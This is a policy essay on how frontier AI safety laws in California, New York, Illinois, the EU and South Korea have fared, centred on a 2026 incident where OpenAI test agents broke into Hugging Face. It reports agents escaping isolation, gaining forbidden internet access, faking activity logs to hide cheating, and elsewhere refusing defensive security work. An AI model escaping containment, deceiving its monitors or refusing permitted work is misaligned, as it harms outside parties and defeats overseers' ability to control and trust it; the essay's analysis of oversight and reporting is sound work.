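Bargaining power probably matters too. California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to Newsom's office, and the EU is too large a market for most developers to leave. British ministers believe their position is weaker. Reynolds went further and said that no single country could pass a frontier law on its own, although South Korea had already done so.

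Party politics could also explain part of the pattern. Democrats governed all three states, which gave their governors a reason to oppose Trump on AI. But Democrats also governed California when SB 1047 failed, and no Republican in the Illinois House voted against that state's bill.

These conclusions rest on nine cases, which aren't independent. New York and Illinois borrowed much of their text from California, so treating their laws as separate confirmations would count some of the same causes twice. The lead sponsors from all three states also work together, and made a joint appeal to AI companies in 2026 (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office). A stricter count would have three successes: the EU, South Korea and the three American states as a group.

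Much of the evidence also comes from people who took part. Economic Security California Action has reason to credit its own campaign, and governors like to say they stepped in where Washington failed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter attributes the SB 1047 veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying, but the center's political arm had sponsored the bill. Newsom's decision separates the two Californian cases, and nobody has a comparable account from inside his office.

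## Have the laws survived attempts to weaken or override them?

If a legislator proposes to repeal a law passed after a disaster, survivors and bereaved families can testify against the repeal, and voters remember why the law exists. A law passed before any disaster lacks these defenders, so opponents should find it easier to undo. They may not need to repeal it, since officials can neglect a law for years if no victim complains.

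The American laws test this hypothesis only over a short period. Newsom signed SB 53 just over nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Illinois law was five days old at the time. After that, supporters could cite an incident. The EU's rules on general-purpose models had been law for two years by then.

### Congress and the president against the states

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so Congress could undo SB 53 without California's consent. Its first serious attempt to override state AI laws came before any state had a frontier AI law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's spending bill.

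That margin is poor evidence of support for frontier laws, because the moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing rules on deepfakes and children's safety. Those rules had organized defenders and addressed harms that already had victims.

Republicans tried again in November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were seeking support for adding language to the annual defence bill that would block states from enforcing their AI laws. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter to Congress that singled out the risks to children, as summarised in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The provision was not in the final defence bill, which the House passed on 10 December and the Senate on 17 December.

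Between those two votes, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's statute. This one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, put some states' broadband funding at risk and called for a draft bill to override such laws. The order exempted child safety laws from the draft bill but made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

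The order offered some protection to laws like SB 243, the California chatbot law that bereaved parents had campaigned for, but none to SB 53, which was backed by an expert report. This difference is the best evidence for the hypothesis.

California also defended its frontier AI rules by pointing to people harmed by other kinds of AI, because frontier models had not yet produced victims of their own. *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, a statement from Governor Newsom's office, lists the rules on frontier models and catastrophic harm alongside laws against scam robocalls, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm. It stresses the danger to children and older people.

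### The federal bills of 2026

This defence works best when opponents attack every state AI law at once. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, more narrowly targeted state laws on the *development* of AI, which include SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would suspend those laws for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, even though Trahan is one of them. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) adds that the draft would write several existing federal AI programmes into law.

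Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to override state AI laws while also imposing a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic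 had been the first major developer to endorse SB 53, so a company's support for a state law doesn't guarantee that it will oppose every federal replacement.

A federal law can override a state law without weakening protection. A federal requirement for audits twice a year would be stricter than the one in Illinois, where audits are yearly and start only in 2028. A federal power to block releases would revive a provision that was in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and in the RAISE Act until Hochul removed it. Some Democrats also want federal rules. Ro Khanna, one of the California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the federal level was the better place to regulate AI.

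The risk for the states is that negotiations could weaken the federal duties, as they weakened the states' own, but leave in the clause overriding state law. A weak federal law could then replace SB 53 and leave the public with less protection than it has now.

Supporters of preemption often complain of a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws. While the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) pointed out that bringing it closer to SB 53 would help the states answer this complaint. The rewrite dropped New York's ban on risky deployments, but it also removed one of the better arguments for overriding both laws. SB 53 also lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

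*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November 2026, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The gridlock that kept Congress from passing its own frontier law has also protected the states' laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, whether they regulate AI companies or override state laws.

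### Lawsuits against neighbouring laws

A company could also ask a court to strike down a frontier law. Elon Musk's xAI has sued over two state AI laws, but neither is a frontier law. One is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Simpson in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI challenged the other, Colorado's AI Act, on 9 April 2026.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's AI training data transparency law, matters for SB 53 because both laws force companies to publish information. xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and the Fifth Amendment by making the company give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was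 likely to win, The American Bazaar reported.

xAI appealed. Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration and joined a brief defending the law, warns that the outcome could affect transparency rules well beyond California. The risk to SB 53 is real but probably smaller, because companies can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under it. There is some irony in this. Wiener replaced SB 1047's ban on risky releases with disclosure because disclosure was easier for the governor to accept, but a duty to publish is easier to attack under the First Amendment than a duty to make a product safe.

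### Money against a sponsor

Opponents of AI regulation also targeted Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill, the political committee Leading the Future named him as its first target. The committee had raised more than $100 million, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

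The campaign against Bores could do little to the RAISE Act, which reached its final form three months before the June 2026 primary. It was presumably meant more to warn legislators in other states. It doesn't seem to have deterred those in Illinois, where the House passed its frontier bill with no votes against while the campaign was under way. It may have deterred legislators elsewhere, but there would be no record of a legislator quietly deciding not to sponsor a bill.

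Supporters of regulation had money too. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Mission Local reports that Wiener, who ran for Congress in 2026, benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. A law passed without a triggering incident can evidently have wealthy defenders, but it then depends on people who work in the industry it regulates.

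### Europe delayed a different part of its law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's technology rules. The largest change would delay the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council both backed moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

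This delay did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission could enforce from August 2026, as scheduled. The proposal would even have expanded the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of AI products that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

The EU delayed the high-risk rules before the model rules, and cost and readiness explain that choice better than whether anyone had been harmed. The high-risk rules affect far more companies, and the technical standards that were supposed to explain how to comply were late. The model rules affect a small number of developers, most of which had already signed the Code of Practice. If laws without victims were the easiest to undo, the EU should have delayed the model rules first, because no one had suffered the kind of catastrophe that the systemic-risk rules address, while discrimination in hiring and lending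 has identifiable victims.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it intends to use them firmly. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to reply, a process that often takes more than a year in other areas of EU law. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

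### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its record in practice is less reassuring than its record of surviving attempts in Washington to override it.

Anthropic published a framework in December 2025, before the deadline, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI's framework commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three risk tiers for each.

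The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI then failed to follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no risk tiers in the published documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed these models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Under that policy, it rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and described the older policy as the foundation of its approach.

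OpenAI may have kept its promise to assess the models by assigning the tiers privately, but the public would have no way to check. An outside auditor could have settled the question quickly, but SB 53 doesn't require one. Even if the state proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

In February, the same watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company denied that too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). State legislators knew no more about compliance than the public did. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

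The public knows even less about incident reports. Companies submit them confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The governor and legislators can see them, though sometimes only in redacted form (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly report on the incidents the state has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

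The state did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion a reportable incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The office's conclusion is open to question. Nobody was physically hurt, which rules out most of the law's categories, but one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. According to Mission Local's account of the METR investigation, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators published this in late August, after Snow had spoken. The law also requires that the deception materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception, so the second requirement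 may well have been met, but it is harder to judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

### An older law does the enforcing

At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI.

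The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a much older doctrine that lets the state act against conduct endangering the community. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other statutes forbid. But SB 53 provides only for fines, while the older laws also let a court order a company to stop what it is doing.

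Some of the allegations describe the conduct SB 53 was supposed to expose. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how carefully it monitored its tests. The complaint says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give the state details of all these incidents. California learned about them by investigating after an attack had become public. Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the suit singled OpenAI out.

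In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about how much detail is required. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can evaluate models independently. Staffing matters because an emergency office used to handling fires and earthquakes now has to judge what a model's behaviour means. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since gone to work there.

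They add that SB 53 is not ready for AI that fully automates its own research and development. If this made models improve much faster, a framework reviewed once a year could be out of date within weeks.

### Does a law need victims to survive?

No state has lost its frontier AI law, and the EU delayed other rules but left its model rules in place. The simple form of the hypothesis, that anticipatory laws are easy to undo, has so far failed.

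A better explanation for the pattern is that companies and their political allies have mostly attacked the laws that burden them most. They challenged AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose commercially sensitive information, and sought delays to Europe's high-risk rules, which affect thousands of businesses. SB 53 places little burden on a large developer, and OpenAI, which had once wanted to follow only federal rules, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Some free-market advocates also accept this kind of law. AEI, a think tank that generally prefers light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

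The lack of victims did matter in two ways. When the Trump administration chose which state laws to spare, it chose those that protect children. Until Hugging Face was attacked, only a small nonprofit with no power to compel an answer had pressed California to check whether companies were keeping their promises.

A stricter law such as SB 1047 might not have lasted as well. Its audits and ban on risky releases would have given companies more reason to sue and to lobby Congress, and its supporters would still have had no victims to point to. If Congress passes a federal law in 2027, the state laws will face their first serious test, and by then an incident will have occurred.

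## What changed after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The damage was limited, and nobody was physically hurt. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its models had broken into four accounts on four outside services.

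The intrusion began as a laboratory test, but it counts as a realized harm because it affected a company outside the test. It was also the kind of harm that the state laws address, because the models carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed. The attack on the Mexican water utility had not met that condition. Supporters of frontier AI laws therefore had a much better candidate for a triggering incident than any earlier one.

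### A warning, or a badly run test?

Many experts took the intrusion as a warning about autonomous AI. Two of them spoke to Kahn and Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stressed that no human was in the loop, nobody had intended the attack and it had caused real harm. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

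Others blamed OpenAI, which had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and then failed to keep the models isolated. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called this "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (quoted in Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Klonick, a law professor, argued that OpenAI's account also served as an advertisement, because a model that hacks a company by accident sounds powerful. She thought the evidence pointed to an ordinary firm cutting corners.

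Later evidence supports both readings. In August, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had seen agents (models acting on their own over many steps) getting forbidden internet access in late May. The security team began investigating on 5 July, fixed some of the problems and let testing resume without understanding how serious the behaviour was, which looks like poor management. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that roughly 700 agents had taken part in compromising Hugging Face and that agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Weak isolation explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they tried to hide what they were doing.

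The two readings can both be true, and the difference matters mostly because they suggest different laws. People who fear the models tend to want laws that allow them to be shut down or that limit building them. Klonick preferred mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies run their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

In this case, her remedies look more useful. Hugging Face dates the end of the attack to 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. A shutdown power would probably not have stopped the attack, because nobody who could have used it knew about the attack in time. An audit in June might have found the weak isolation, and a duty to report what the team saw in May might have brought in outsiders before July. A shutdown power could still help in a later incident that lasts longer or does more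 damage after someone notices it.

### Why SB 53 did not clearly require a report

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the public learned of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no current policy on frontier models would have forced them to tell even a government. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded, a little more cautiously, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws "arguably" did not apply.

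Three of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident clearly don't fit the Hugging Face break-in. One requires a catastrophe. The other two, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is killed or injured, so OpenAI would not have had to report a loss of control over its agents in the test if nobody was hurt.

The remaining type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does not require an injury. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

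In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public reports didn't mention any attempt to hide. METR's later findings make deception much easier to establish, and the condition about testing is probably met too.

Arnold and Llerena thought the remaining condition, on catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries is far from mass casualties. But there is a reasonable case that the intrusion satisfies it, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, as happened here. OpenAI itself wrote that without proper safeguards agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Requiring more than such an attack to demonstrate increased risk would seem to rule out almost everything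 short of a disaster.

A company could still argue that the incident revealed an existing risk but did not increase it. The wording allows either reading, and no court has ruled on the question, although California's emergency office decided that the incident fell below the threshold.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a developer has a duty to report only once it knows that a model deceived it and that the deception increased the risk of catastrophe. Investigators often need a report before they can find out either.

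Even if a report had been mandatory, California would have learned little from it, because SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline starting that day would have expired on 4 August. By then OpenAI had voluntarily published more than the law requires, but only because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and made it public first. A company whose models break into a less vigilant business may not face the same pressure to disclose.

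Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that voluntarily share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI's case supports this, since a senator used the company's own incident report as grounds for investigating it.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap, and New York's was not yet in force.

Europe's rules are broader on this point. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. The code less clearly covers a test inside a company. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, but an internal research model did most of the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that Americans may eventually learn about such incidents from the European Commission, because the AI Act allows it to share confidential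 information with countries that sign an agreement.

By July the White House was in effect requiring companies to test leading models before release, but this did not cover models that companies only use internally. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July after talks with the government about its safeguards, and Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to the same day. To cover internal models, Toner proposed running the pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every three months, on the best model inside each company. SB 53 normally requires confidential risk summaries every three months, but developers decide how to assess the risks.

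### What governments have done since

Most of the responses by early December 2026 were proposals, investigations or lawsuits. The table lists the main ones by date.

| Date (2026) | Proposed or requested | Ordered by an executive | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | AI Kill Switch Act in the US House | | |
| First half of September | Sanders–Casar bill to pause advanced AI development | | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
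| 10 September | Senate subcommittee opens an inquiry into OpenAI | | |
| 18 September | | Newsom orders a review of California's AI safety laws | |
| 29 September | Advocacy group asks a court to restrain OpenAI's agents | | |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | | |
| End of September | | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | |
| October | Becker's bill on the pace of AI development in California | | |
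| 16 November | California's attorney general sues OpenAI | | |
| 18 November | California agency recommends mandatory standards and shutdown authority | | |
| 1 December | Newsom announces plans for a second order | | |

#### Washington

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Klonick, it would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models that took at least $100 million of computing to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. The government could also order a risky model to be shut down or restricted (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Penalties would reach $20 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

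Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the breach on 10 September. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Also on 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

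ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) also describes a much more drastic plan by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Those who took part agreed more about the problem than about a remedy. Hawley favoured making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might already apply, but that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent. He suggested making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.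 That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which prompted the hearing, unless a court treated Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

Senators from both parties worried about falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. The disagreement matters for legislation because it concerns the downside of acting, and senators can't learn what China would do from an incident at an American company.

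The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

The breach gave supporters of frontier AI laws a victim, but Hugging Face did not campaign for new rules the way Megan Garcia had for California's chatbot law. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He told Kahn and Forlini that companies under attack need open models without restrictions, because the American models his team tried had refused much of the defensive work.

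#### Sacramento

In early September, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside scrutiny of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent. The laws prepare a supply of qualified assessors, which addresses TechNet's complaint in Illinois that auditors had no national standards. They don't appear to require frontier developers to hire an assessor, since Newsom asked his agencies two weeks later whether the state should require it.

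Newsom made that request in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the feasibility of four changes to state law:

- placing independent assessors inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
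- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

Newsom specified that the wider definition should cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. This is the clearest link between the summer's events and a particular legal change, because it addresses the gap those events exposed. But a governor can't amend SB 53 by executive order. The order directs state agencies and places no new duty on OpenAI or any other developer.

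At an October hearing, California lawmakers questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The agency's 85-page report, which Newsom's office released on 18 November, went beyond the four questions. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent assessors would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more types of incident and have a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor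 without human input.

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had since drafted bills based on the report. He planned an order the following week to let agencies start preparing for them. *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a "pacing" bill. Becker's office says his bill aims to keep safety in step with rapidly escalating capabilities (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). Attorney General Rob Bonta is also backing a bill to put "speed limits" on AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

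### Which measures began before July?

Neither of the enacted laws began as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described a pair of bills on independent assessments, which already had sponsors, on 18 June, more than three weeks before the intrusion. The incident may have helped the bills pass their final votes or made Newsom more willing to sign them. In his September order, he said he had taken his recent actions "against the backdrop" of revelations about AI agents and bioweapons.

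Several of the proposals also contain older ideas. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, which is why Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom vetoed. Several earlier bills had also included independent audits. Lieu and Moran had probably prepared much of the AI Kill Switch Act beforehand, or borrowed from texts that others had prepared, because it appeared within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Its revenue figure also matches SB 53's, and its computing-cost figure matches SB 1047's. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict this reuse of ready-made proposals.

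The newer ideas would let the state itself order a shutdown and cap self-improving AI. Neither power was in SB 1047 or SB 53, and both go well beyond what the Hugging Face intrusion showed to be necessary. The July intrusion did not involve an AI model designing its successor, so the case for a cap depends on forecasts, as the case for SB 53 did.

The Trump administration had also started to abandon its hands-off approach before July. In April, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials. In early June, Trump issued an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Kahn and Forlini report that later that week the government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and a related model, which forced Anthropic to disable them for everyone. The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6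 Sol. Federal activity after July therefore can't all be counted as an effect of the intrusion.

### What else was alarming people?

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of many incidents that became public at about the same time. The day before OpenAI admitted its role, it described a separate case in which a model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. By September the public had also heard about Anthropic agents that had broken out of tests and attacked outside websites. Newsom's order mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that had hacked other companies for months without being detected. By November his office was referring to "dozens" of escapes.

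On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused both companies of putting competition ahead of safety. Former colleagues supported him. Later that week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

The dates suggest that these warnings mattered a great deal. For about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Kill Switch Act was the only significant new proposal in the table. Sanders and Casar's plan, Hawley's inquiry and Newsom's order all came within ten days of Coxon's resignation. If the intrusion alone had been enough to prompt action, more should have happened in August, although Congress's summer recess may explain some of the delay. The detailed reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August also gave politicians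 new facts to act on.

In his letter to Altman, Hawley said he was acting on OpenAI's report about the intrusion, but he also cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The incident probably made such warnings more believable, and the warnings gave politicians a reason to return to an incident that was already two months old. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, had predicted something like this in July, when he told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came soon after the shock of Mythos.

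The midterm elections on 3 November are another possible cause. Candidates had reasons to look tough on an unpopular industry, and most of the entries in the table fall in the last two months of the campaign. But work on the issue continued in California after the vote. Xavier Becerra, newly elected to succeed Newsom, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into the law". Some electoral motives remained, though, because Newsom, who is leaving office, may run for president.

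Because so many causes favored the same response, nobody can say how much of it the intrusion produced. Its influence is clearest in Hawley's inquiry, the two lawsuits and the proposed change to incident reporting, which all deal directly with what happened, and much less clear in the cap on self-improving AI.

### Faster or stricter than the earlier laws?

So far, lawmakers have not acted faster in response to the incident than they did without one. No frontier AI measure in the table that began after OpenAI's disclosure had become law by 5 December, 137 days later. Without a comparable incident, Illinois took 56 days from the amendment that created its bill to the governor's signature. In 2025, California turned SB 53 from a whistleblower bill into a frontier safety law in less than twelve weeks.

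That comparison is too favorable to the earlier laws, because their supporters had been preparing them for years. California's lawmakers also had little time to respond, since their session finished at the end of August, about six weeks after the disclosure, and the new legislature does not meet until 7 December. Congress took almost seventeen months to agree on the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so a law in 2027 would still be quick by that standard.

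Newsom's administration worked faster than before, and the content of its report changed even more than the pace. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his expert group took nearly nine months to publish its final report. In 2026, his agencies took two months to produce one, with advice from four outside experts.

| | SB 53, signed 2025 | SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
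|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Each developer, in its own framework | No new standard for developers | The state |
| Independent checks | Not required | Certifies assessors and registers auditors | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Incidents without injury | Mostly exempt | No change | Wider reporting |
| Shutdown | No power | No power | Verified plan, and state orders in an emergency |
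| Self-improving AI | No limit | No limit | State may impose a cap |

The recommendations are stricter than SB 53 in every row, and in some respects stricter than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He objected then to strict standards for a technology whose risks he thought nobody had properly measured. His administration now proposes that the state write the standards itself. His position has clearly changed, but the incidents, the warnings from industry and his own ambitions all gave him reason to change it, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

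However, comparing a proposal with a finished law exaggerates the change. Late negotiations removed the audits from SB 53 and the deployment ban from the RAISE Act, and companies have not yet had to contest the November recommendations in detail. California's enacted rules for frontier developers are about as strict as they were on the day of the intrusion.

Even the new assessment system will take time. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying independent assessors, and until 1 December 2027 to complete further tasks. A new law could take effect immediately if the legislature passed it in a special session, as Newsom wants, but the decision to call one will probably be Becerra's.

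## Should anyone count on a warning shot to produce AI safety law?

People who worry about AI had expected something like the July intrusion for years, and many thought it would lead to regulation. The day after OpenAI's admission, an article by Kahn and Forlini ran under a headline about whether the attack would be "a wake-up call to finally create AI safety regulation". Five such laws already existed, but the three American ones don't let a state stop a company from training or releasing a model, which is the kind of power many people waiting for a warning shot want.

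People who count on a warning shot believe three things: governments won't pass adequate laws until a warning shot makes the danger credible, governments will pass them once it does, and the warning shot will happen early enough for the laws to matter. Someone who believes the first claim but rejects the other two has no reason to wait for a warning shot.

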